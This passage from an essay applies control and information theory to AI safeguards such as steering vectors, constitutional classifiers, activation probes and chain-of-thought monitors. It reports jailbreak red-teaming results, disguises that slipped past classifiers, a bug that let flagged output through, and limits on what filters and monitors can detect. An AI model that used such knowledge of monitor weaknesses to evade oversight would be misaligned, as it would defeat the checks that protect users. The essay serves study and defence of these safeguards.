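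The developer sets these restrictions once, before the agent starts work, so they have zero bits of variety as premise 2 counts it, like a fixed steering vector. But as long as they hold, they prevent every outcome that depends on a missing permission. In Ashby's game, this is like the developer crossing out some of D's rows before play begins, so that R has fewer moves to answer.

Attenuation reduces usefulness. Cutting off an agent's internet access stops it from leaking a customer's data to a stranger, but also from looking up train times. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 outputs need internet access, and that these include all ten harmful ones. Cutting off access prevents all the harm, but it also blocks 190 of the 990 harmless outputs, or about 19%.

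The developer in this example doesn't need to know which of the 200 outputs are harmful, but knowing more would let the regulator block fewer harmless ones. With a correct list of the ten harmful outputs, it blocks no harmless ones. If the developer knows only that the harmful outputs are among the 200, the regulator has to block 190 harmless ones as well. With no knowledge, the only safe policy is to block everything. Correct lists are hard to get in practice, so most real controllers fall somewhere between these extremes.

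### What a controller gains by looking

How much information a controller needs also depends on what its actions do to the system's states. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd distinguish one-to-one, many-to-one and one-to-many actions. A one-to-one action sends different states to different states, so it leaves their entropy unchanged. A many-to-one action sends several states to the same state, which lowers the entropy if more than one of them was possible. A one-to-many action has a partly random result and can raise the entropy. Sampling the next token from a language model's probabilities is a one-to-many action.

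In Ashby's tables, a column without repeated letters is a one-to-one action, because each disturbance leads to a different outcome, and a column with repeated letters is a many-to-one action.

The main theorem appeared first in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. An open-loop controller chooses without regard to X, as a hand brake does. A closed-loop controller measures X first, and the information it gathers is the mutual information I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C), the amount by which C reduces uncertainty about X. Then

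H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

The left-hand side is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any of its actions could remove without a measurement. Each bit of information from measurement therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit more than ΔH_open.

Their example is a system with a single binary digit and a controller that can either leave the digit alone or flip it (logical NOT). Both actions are one-to-one, so ΔH_open is zero. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it has one bit of entropy, and a controller that can't see the digit can't reduce it. Always flipping only exchanges the two values, and flipping at random doesn't help either. If the digit is 1 nine times out of ten, flipping it at random half the time raises its entropy from 0.47 bits to one bit.

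A controller that can see the digit flips it when it is 1 and leaves it alone when it is 0. The result is always 0, so the controller has gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd also consider a faulty sensor. If it misreads a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 one time in ten, the controller gathers only 0.53 bits and removes the same amount. But a third action that set the digit to 0 whatever it was before would give a perfect result without any sensor.

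Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in the longer paper. Once the controller has chosen an action c, that action treats every state that could have led to the choice in the same way, just as an open-loop action would. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_open of the remaining uncertainty, so on average H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities and subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem.

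The proof requires ΔH_open to be the maximum over all distributions of starting states, including ones that never occur when the controller is switched off. For example, a system might have four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and a controller with two actions. The first action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 unchanged. The second sends 3 and 4 to state 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. If the controller acts without observing the state, either action removes half a bit of entropy.

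If the controller learns whether the state is in the lower or the upper pair, which takes one bit, it can pick the action that merges that pair. It then always reaches state 1 and removes both bits. This is more than 0.5 + 1, but the theorem still holds because each action removes a full bit when the state is certain to be in the pair it merges, so the limit is 1 + 1. A many-to-one action can therefore be much more useful to a controller that has some information about when to use it.

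The theorem sets no useful limit on the pass-or-block regulator. Blocking replaces each of the 1,000 outputs with the same refusal, so ΔH_open is already 9.97 bits, which is all the entropy the outputs have.

The situation changes if the developer counts blocking a harmless output as a failure, as well as passing a harmful one. Passing then succeeds only with harmless outputs and blocking only with harmful ones, so neither action guarantees success by itself. The controller that can only leave a digit alone or flip it faces the same problem. To succeed every time, the regulator has to gather 0.081 bits per output, as much as Shannon's observer had to send per digit.

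So a developer who cares only about preventing harm needs no information about the outputs, and one who also wants the model to remain useful needs only 0.081 bits rather than 9.97.

### Adding a vector, clamping a feature and replacing a response

Touchette and Lloyd don't discuss language models, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Adding a fixed steering vector to a model's activations is a one-to-one action. For example, adding the vector (3, 0) to the two-number activations (2, 5), (4, 5) and (4, 1) gives (5, 5), (7, 5) and (7, 1). All three have moved, but they are still different from one another and the same distances apart. Apart from rounding errors, the same holds for activations with thousands of numbers.

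Steering shifts the activations at the layer where the program adds the vector, but it doesn't reduce their spread. Both ΔH_open and I(X;C) are zero there, so by the theorem entropy cannot fall. The strict form of Ashby's law also applies, because a column of shifted states contains no repeats. The argument against narrow controllers is therefore correct about steering vectors at this layer.

A vector whose strength depends on a measurement can do more than one with a fixed strength. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that estimates a quantity and subtracts the estimate from it. Suppose the quantity is spread evenly over an interval, and a sensor reports which of eight equal parts it lies in. The controller can shift each part by a different amount so that all eight overlap. This shrinks the spread to an eighth of its width, which removes three bits, the same number the sensor supplied.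 Each shift is one-to-one, so the whole reduction comes from the measurement. Steering with eight strengths could do the same along the vector's direction, provided the program measured the activation before choosing the strength.

Clamping, by contrast, sets the activation along a feature to a chosen value, whatever it was before. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. If a program clamps the first number in the earlier example to 3, the three activations become (3, 5), (3, 5) and (3, 1). The first two are now identical, so their original difference can't affect later layers. Clamping is therefore many-to-one, but it removes variety in only one direction, and the thousands of other directions may still carry some of the same information.

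A program that clamps a feature has to read the feature's current value to work out how much to add. We can describe this as a measurement followed by a shift, or as a single many-to-one action that needs no measurement. Clamping removes the same amount of entropy under either description, and only the term of the theorem that accounts for it changes.

Replacing a whole response with a refusal is many-to-one too, and it leaves nothing of what the model wrote.

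But the limit on steering holds only at the layer where the program adds the vector. Later layers may merge states that were still distinct after the addition. Many neural networks contain units that output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. Inputs of 1, 2 and 3 pass through such a unit unchanged. Subtracting 4 from each first gives −3, −2 and −1, and the unit then outputs zero for all three. The combined operation is therefore many-to-one, even though the subtraction alone is one-to-one.

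A language model's last step merges states on a far larger scale. If the program always picks the most probable token, a vast number of possible activations lead to only about 100,000 tokens. A shift at a middle layer can therefore make the text less varied, for example by pushing many different prompts towards the same phrase, or more varied, by separating states that later layers would otherwise have merged. The theorem rules out neither effect, and only experiments can establish what a given vector does to the text.

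### Low entropy in the wrong place

Entropy depends on how spread out the outcomes are, not on where they are. A water bath that stays at exactly 45°C has very low entropy even if it should be at 37°C. The same problem arises with the pass-or-block regulator if blocking a harmless output counts as a failure. Passing everything then succeeds 99% of the time and blocking everything succeeds 1% of the time, but the entropy of success and failure is 0.081 bits in both cases.

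Ashby says that a good thermostat should keep the temperature within close limits and that those limits should match the desired ones. The law of requisite variety covers only the first requirement. Touchette and Lloyd also accept that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they call the ability to limit it "a prerequisite to control".

Even that claim is too strong if the aim is to stay inside an acceptable set. Suppose a model's responses score from 1 to 10 for rudeness, with all scores equally likely, and anything above 7 is unacceptable. An intervention that lowers every score by three produces scores from −2 to 7. Their entropy is still 3.32 bits, and the controller has measured nothing, but every response is now acceptable. A fixed shift can be enough whenever the full range of behaviour fits inside the acceptable set.

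A single shift isn't enough when the acceptable set is too narrow. If only four adjacent scores were acceptable, no single shift could fit ten scores into them. The controller would need at least three different shifts (10/4, rounded up) and enough information about each response to choose the right one. The strict form of Ashby's law does limit steering here, but the limit depends on the width of the acceptable set relative to the spread of scores along one scale, not on how many different texts the model could write.

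Developers often use steering to change an average, such as the share of malicious requests that a model refuses. If a steering vector raises that share from 10% to 50%, and a stronger one raises it to 90%, both changes are large improvements for the developer. But the entropy of the model's decision to refuse or comply rises from 0.47 bits to one bit with the first change, then falls back to 0.47 bits with the second. Scoring the vectors by the entropy they remove would therefore count the first change as a step backward and the two together as no improvement.

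An average can also be the wrong target. A room can average a comfortable 20°C while swinging between 0 and 40°C. Cutting harmful outputs from ten in 1,000 to one in 1,000 would be a great success if the goal were to make them less frequent. But a service that produced a million responses a day would still send out about 1,000 harmful ones, and if a single one could do serious damage, the service's behaviour would still be outside the acceptable set.

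## What a classifier or monitor has to know

The pass-or-block regulator needs only 0.081 bits of information per decision if it has a correct list of the ten harmful outputs, but somebody has to compile that list first. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten outputs from 1,000, so identifying the right ten takes about 78 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

The two figures are consistent. A list settles all 1,000 decisions in advance, and 1,000 decisions at 0.081 bits each come to 81 bits. (The list needs slightly fewer because it always contains exactly ten outputs.)

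Ashby's law doesn't measure this knowledge, because V(R) counts only the regulator's moves. A regulator that blocked ten outputs at random would have the same two moves, and about nine times in ten it would miss every harmful output. A regulator with a one-bit action therefore needs variety mainly in what it can sense, because it has to tell many situations apart to know which move to make.

### From a list to a rule

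A classifier for a real language model has to identify harmful responses by applying a rule, because nobody can list them all. If 1% of the 10^2,500 possible 500-token responses were harmful, the list would take about 10^2,499 bits. A classifier with 8 billion 16-bit parameters holds about 10^11 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

A short rule can cover a large set if the members have something in common. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are numbered and the harmful ones are 991 to 1,000. The rule "block everything above 990" takes about ten bits to specify, because only the cut-off has to be chosen. If there are a million outputs and the top 10,000 are harmful, specifying the cut-off takes 20 bits, while listing the harmful outputs takes about 81,000.

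Most sets have no such regularity. Rules of up to 40 bits can describe at most 2.2 × 10^12 different sets, which is fewer than one in 100 billion of the possible sets of ten outputs. If harmful outputs were scattered at random, the regulator would need a nearly complete list of them. Classifiers are possible because harmful texts resemble one another. Instructions for making a chemical weapon, for example, share a subject and a purpose in any wording or language.

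How short a rule can be also depends on what its user already knows. "Block instructions for purifying restricted chemicals" is enough for a chemist but useless to a program that can only compare strings of letters. Developers get round this by building classifiers out of language models, which have already learned a good deal of chemistry and many ways of phrasing things. The full rule is then the sentence plus everything the classifier needs in order to apply it. (Whether this makes the classifier a model of what it regulates, as premise 4 demands, is a separate question.)

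### When the text isn't enough

Whether a request is harmful can depend on facts that aren't in its text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine developer and a would-be attacker could type the same question, and a classifier that reads only the question must treat them alike.

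Information theory has a general result for this, the data-processing inequality. Let Y be whether a request is harmful, T the text that the classifier reads and F its flag. If F depends only on T, then

I(Y;F) ≤ I(Y;T)

A classifier's flag can't carry more information about harm than the text does, however large the classifier is. If one in fifty people who ask a particular question means harm, the developer can only refuse or answer all fifty, unless the classifier gets other information about them.

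Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier fires, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Unlike a stock refusal, Opus 5's answer varies with the question. Anthropic accepts those answers because the weaker model can give an attacker less help.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. The action stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from better sensing. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, since legitimate and dangerous ones are hard to tell apart. Anthropic also has a verification programme that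 gives life sciences professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards. In the inequality, this adds the user's identity to T.

Pieces that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, a hallway lamp may have a switch at each end of the hall, either of which turns the lamp on or off. Seeing both switches is enough to know whether the lamp is on, but seeing only one gives no information about it. Similarly, a message with a bank card number and another with a PIN may each look harmless to a filter that checks messages one at a time.

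Checking combinations of messages takes a lot of computation. A thousand messages form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A filter that takes a whole conversation as input doesn't have to test every group separately, but it can't connect messages that never appear in the same input.

A third difficulty arises when the text contains all the relevant information but the judge lacks the skill to interpret it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The data-processing inequality does not rule out a perfect flag here, because it limits only the information available and does not account for how hard that information is to extract.

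### Rare harm and false alarms

A classifier that is rarely wrong can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,095 flags are right, or about 9%.

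| Harmful requests | Share caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags per million requests | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 1,100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 195 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 10,490 | 91% |

Catching the last 5% of harmful requests barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that share to about half. If harmful requests were a hundred times more common, nine in ten flags would be correct without either improvement.

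Entropy is a poor measure of how hard this task is. When one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect decision carries an average of 0.081 bits of information. At one in 10,000, it carries only 0.0015 bits, because "harmless" is nearly always the right answer. The regulator then needs less information per request, but its false alarms can far outnumber the harmful requests it catches.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what follows a flag. If the system refuses flagged requests, it turns away about one harmless user in 1,000, which many developers would accept. If a monitor sends flagged requests to reviewers who spend ten minutes on each, a million requests create about 182 hours of work, more than nine-tenths of it on false alarms. The reviewers' time, a concern raised in work on human oversight, then limits how many flags they can check.

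One remedy is to check in two stages. Suppose a first classifier that needs little compute passes on 5% of all requests, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones. About one in 500 of those 50,000 requests is harmful. If the classifier from the example then checks only these, with the same error rates, it catches 93 harmful requests and raises about 50 false alarms. About 65% of its flags are now right, but the two stages together miss two more harmful requests than that classifier would alone. The calculation assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both classifiers wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second stage helps much less.

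### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for filters of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Their chemistry constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each category, and the researchers add translated and rephrased versions. They then train two smaller language models on these examples.

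One of the two classifiers reads the user's prompt. The other scores the response after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. A classifier that can stop a 500-token response at any point, or let it finish, has 501 possible actions. That is about nine bits of variety, which is more than an allow-or-block decision has but far less than the variety of the responses.

Sharma and colleagues first had about 183 active participants try to get past a prototype. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. None of them got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a real product.

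The researchers then expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. In an automated test with chemical-weapons questions, the new system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, and used 23.7% more compute. These results suggest that the new system is practical, but it faced only automated tests. The strongest evidence about human attackers comes from the earlier prototype, which was impractical to use.

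The expanded list of harmless categories matters for the argument about variety because a classifier that had learned only what to block would also block much that resembles it. The developers therefore also had to supply knowledge about harmless chemistry.

A filter that lets some harmful answers through may still prevent a harmful project. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a many-step process where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten steps and the attacker needs a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. An attacker who can fill the gaps from a textbook would have a better chance.

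An accurate classifier is useless if the system doesn't act on its flags or the classifier isn't running. One participant in the prototype test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the content, and a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported a larger lapse, in which Anthropic's contractors had used its models without those classifiers for eleven months.

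The successor system shows how much a developer can gain by changing only what a classifier reads and how it reads it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs, all of which act by stopping the exchange:

| System | What it reads | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
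| Previous generation | Prompt and response separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Response together with prompt | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | The same, after a cheaper classifier has screened it | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | The model's activations, then suspicious exchanges in full | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A classifier that read the response together with the prompt halved the rate of serious jailbreaks, those that got substantial answers to more than five target questions. This is expected if some harm is visible only in the combination of the two. Screening traffic first with a classifier that needed less compute, along with newer models and more efficient software, then cut total compute by a factor of 5.4. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

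The tests found too few jailbreaks to rank the designs with confidence. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four jailbreaks, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about one time in nine. The tests also differed in some of their questions and rewards. The savings in computing are much better established. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

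### Monitors that read activations

The production system is so cheap because its first stage uses calculations that the guarded model has already done. This stage is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p(harm) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

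A probe with fewer than 200,000 weights contains very little knowledge of chemistry. It can work because the model it guards has to interpret a question to answer it, and a weighted sum of the model's activations can pick out some of that interpretation. The sensing part of a regulator still needs a lot of variety, but the developer doesn't have to build all of it separately.

A single token with an unusual activation can cause such a probe to raise a false alarm, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training. Their labels also apply to whole exchanges, so when a harmful exchange begins with several harmless sentences, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless. They avoid this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm.

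A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 performed almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe missed only about 1.4% of the attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. Its scores agreed less closely with those of two separate classifiers than the classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so a probe is useful alongside a classifier. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone.

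In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the combined system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 55,000 and 500 out of every million. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 95% of those, 19% of its refusals would be correct, about twice the share in the earlier single-stage example.

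*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the two-stage design to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected the great majority of candidates. The paper also cites evidence that a probe backed by a language model keeps most of the language model's accuracy and needs little more computation than the probe alone.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) derives "concept vectors" from a model's layers and uses them both to steer the model and to monitor it. Steering adds the vectors to the activations, while monitoring measures how far the activations point along them. The sign of a vector matters only for steering, where the wrong sign pushes the model away from the concept. A monitor can learn which end of the scale corresponds to the concept.

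A developer can also use detection to decide when to steer. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that some safeguards in Fable 5 limit the model's effectiveness through steering vectors, altered prompts or small changes to its parameters. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Applying a steering vector to so few requests requires a way to detect them.

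Many monitors of AI agents read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. These monitors work only as well as that text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved the first, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest the same, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that monitors depend on are weakening.

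By the data-processing inequality, a better judge can't recover reasoning that never appears in the text. Activations may still contain it, which is one reason to develop probes. But a probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, and each new model needs a new probe because activations differ between models.

### Whether a weaker judge is enough

Developers want a classifier or monitor that costs much less to run than the model it checks, which usually means a less capable one. A less capable one may be enough, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished one by reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Recognising harm can be easier still. A filter can block a recipe for a nerve agent without determining whether it would work, because blocking a faulty recipe does no damage.

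Disguising a request can also make the stronger model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions disguised in two ways that had got past earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

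A small judge may be adequate for a given task, but larger judges do better. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. They see little point in a filter as powerful as the model, since its owner could use the filter in place of the model and would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. They conclude that developers can't make an AI system safe with external filters alone.

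This is a limit on what a filter can detect. Ball and colleagues find similar barriers for filters that can rewrite a prompt as well as reject it, so giving the filter more actions doesn't solve the problem. In that respect, their theorem is a better argument against simple controllers than the law of requisite variety, because it applies even when one of the available actions would be entirely effective.

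But the theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways, but say that weaknesses that seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in 2016. The theorem also applies only to filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability. A filter that blocks everything, or nearly everything on a dangerous subject, can still prevent harm while making the model less useful, as Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 was meant to do.

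The experiments measure how often particular attackers succeed. They can't guarantee that no attack exists, so they don't refute the theorem. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Filters that read the model's responses have more information to work with. Ball and colleagues agree that such filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Where harm is hard to judge, they prove a further limit that applies even to some filters that run for longer than the model, so more computing time does not guarantee that a filter will work.

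A classifier can also be weaker than the model it guards overall without being weaker in the area it monitors. A small classifier trained on chemical weapons may recognise dangerous chemistry about as well as the model does, even if it can't write a poem or prove a theorem, so the owner would have good reason to keep both the classifier and the model.

The prompt-filter theorem assumes a filter that has far less computing time than the model and lacks full access to its internals. An activation probe also adds very little computation, but it reads the results of the model's computation, so its speed alone doesn't make the theorem apply to it. If the model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, the decoded meaning may appear in the activations. Researchers would have to test each model to find out whether a weighted sum of the activations can detect it.

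## How few inputs can steer many states

A steering vector pushes a model's activations along one direction, but the activations have thousands of dimensions. That mismatch doesn't by itself establish premise 2, because a single input can sometimes bring a system with thousands of dimensions to any state its operator chooses. Rudolf Kalman, an engineer and mathematician, worked out around 1960 when this is possible.

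### One push and two quantities

Kalman's condition applies to linear systems, which follow the rule

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers, and u is the input at each step. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes which parts of the state the input changes directly.

Take an object on a frictionless track, whose state consists of its position and its velocity. At each step the velocity changes the position, and a push changes the velocity:

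position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t)

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + u(t)

The object starts at rest at position 0. A push of +1 gives it a velocity of 1, but it is still at 0. A push of −1 at the next step leaves it at rest at position 1. The operator has moved the object one unit without directly controlling its position.

Two pushes can reach any other combination. For example, pushes of 5 and −3 bring the object to position 5 with a velocity of 2. By the end, the first push has had time to change both the position and the velocity, while the second has changed only the velocity, so the operator can use the first push to set the position and the second to correct the velocity.

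In a system with n dimensions, a push of size 1 at the last step changes the final state by B. The same push one step earlier changes it by AB, and n−1 steps earlier by A^(n−1)B. If none of these n effects is a linear combination of the others, n pushes of the right sizes can reach any state. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) states this condition as a requirement that the matrix [B AB … A^(n−1)B] have full rank.

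Two identical toy cars driven by the same remote control fail this test, even though their combined state has only four dimensions. The remote's single input affects both cars in the same way, so if they start a metre apart at the same speed, no series of signals can bring them together.

These examples are consistent with the law of requisite variety because a push can be any number, so even a single push has unlimited variety. An operator who wants to produce any combination of 1,000 positions and 1,000 velocities has to choose among a million pairs of pushes, which takes about 20 bits. Kalman's condition shows only that the number of dimensions an input acts on is a poor guide to how many states it can reach.

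An input also gains variety when a controller uses it repeatedly. Choosing among eight steering strengths once per response gives three bits of variety, but choosing at each of 500 tokens gives 1,500 bits. That is more than ten times the 130 bits estimated earlier for a very predictable response, although many different sequences of choices may produce the same text.

### What a single input costs

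Kalman's condition guarantees that a suitable series of pushes exists, but the pushes may have to be very large. Engineers measure the effort as control energy, the sum of the squared pushes. Pasqualetti and colleagues give the example of a chain of n nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next at every step, and the operator can push only the first node. Bringing the last node to 1 therefore takes a push of 2^(n−1). For ten nodes that is a push of 512 and an energy of 262,144, and for 20 nodes the energy is about 275 billion.

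Extra inputs reduce the cost dramatically. Consider a symmetric network, in which any two nodes influence each other equally, and suppose that any disturbance shrinks by at least half at each step. With n nodes, of which the operator can push m, the bound that Pasqualetti and colleagues prove puts the energy for the hardest target at 0.75 × 4^(n/m − 1) or more, with n/m rounded up. For 100 nodes this gives:

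| Nodes the operator can push | Energy for the hardest target, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^59 |
| 10 | 196,608 |
| 25 | 48 |
| 50 | 3 |

*On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) treats a class of networks as practically impossible to control if the energy required grows without bound as the number of nodes increases, even where Kalman's condition holds. To keep the energy constant as such a network grows, the operator has to add inputs in proportion to its size.

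These results are control theory's best support for premise 2, but they concern the hardest target. Setting the first node of the chain to 1 takes an energy of 1, however long the chain is. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) reports that, with randomly chosen inputs and targets, the few targets farthest from any input account for most of the energy. Shifting one feature may therefore take far less effort than setting every activation. The effort still matters because strong steering tends to damage a model's text.

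The operator also has to know A and B. Suppose the operator has overlooked friction that reduces the object's velocity by 10% at each step. After pushes of +1 and −1, the object is at position 1 as planned, but its velocity is −0.1 instead of zero. It then creeps back, ever more slowly, to where it started, so a small error in the model has undone the whole movement. An operator who measured the velocity could correct it with one more push.

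### Bits for whatever diverges

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information that such corrections require. Suppose a system's deviations from its target multiply by 2 at each step in one direction, by 1.5 in a second and by 0.5 in a third. If the controller's information shows only that the deviation lies somewhere in a box, one step later that box will be twice as long, 1.5 times as wide and half as high.

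The area of the box in the two growing directions has tripled. To keep up, the controller needs a message at each step that narrows the possibilities to a third, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In general, the rate R in bits per step has to satisfy

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

where the sum covers only the growth factors λᵢ that are larger than 1 in size. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several groups with versions of this theorem, including Tatikonda and Mitter, and Nair and Evans, who covered noisy systems. If the link itself is noisy, each growing direction needs its own reliable stream of messages, as *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows.

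The third direction in the example adds nothing to the total because deviations along it die out without control, and a million more directions like it would add nothing either. How much information a controller needs depends on which directions diverge and how fast, so it can need less for a very large system than for a small one.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows how little information can be enough to stabilize a system. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and a random disturbance then adds or subtracts up to 1. The controller knows at the start that the deviation is between −8 and 8, and after that it learns only the sign at each step. If the sign is positive, the deviation will be between 0 and 12 after it grows, so the controller subtracts 6. That leaves it between −6 and 6, or between −7 and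 7 after the disturbance. Repeating this with each new range shrinks the limit to 6.25, then 5.69, and on towards 4.

If disturbances have no upper limit, a single large one can push the deviation outside the range the controller covers. Kostina and colleagues solve this by using an occasional bit to report whether the deviation is still in range. If it isn't, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the deviation. They prove that one bit per step is enough for any growth factor of at least 1 and less than 2.

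But "stable" here means that the deviation stays bounded on average, which may not be good enough. In the example with limited disturbances, one bit per step keeps the deviation within about ±4. If only deviations within ±2 are acceptable, the controller needs more information. Four possible messages instead of two would bring the limit down to ±1.6. No number of messages could bring it below ±1, because each new disturbance arrives after the controller has acted.

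For a language model, the theorem suggests asking which departures from acceptable behaviour grow if nobody corrects them. An agent's false assumption may need a lot of correction if it leads to one bad decision after another, while a slightly rude phrase that the model drops in the next sentence needs none. But the theorem covers linear systems, and a language model is nonlinear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* warns that in nonlinear systems, returning to a point, staying inside a set and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

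### Which outputs a request can reach

Researchers can test a model's controllability without knowing its equations. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) do this in *GenCtrl* by measuring one attribute of the model's output, such as a text's formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A value is reachable from a given opening prompt if some permitted series of requests produces it. The model is controllable over a range if every value in the range is reachable from every opening prompt, or, in a weaker version, from most opening prompts.

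They estimate both properties by sampling. Suppose the scale has ten bands, and a researcher wants to find every band that comes up at least 5% of the time. The chance of missing one such band in m samples is at most 0.95^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 10 × 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at 104 samples. The guarantee assumes almost nothing about the model except that the attribute has a limited range.

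In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues put only one number, the desired formality, into a fixed template that asked for a story. A script then told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, for up to five rounds. None of the three small models they tested could reach the full range of formality this way. When the first request also included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach it from at least 90% of opening prompts, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't.

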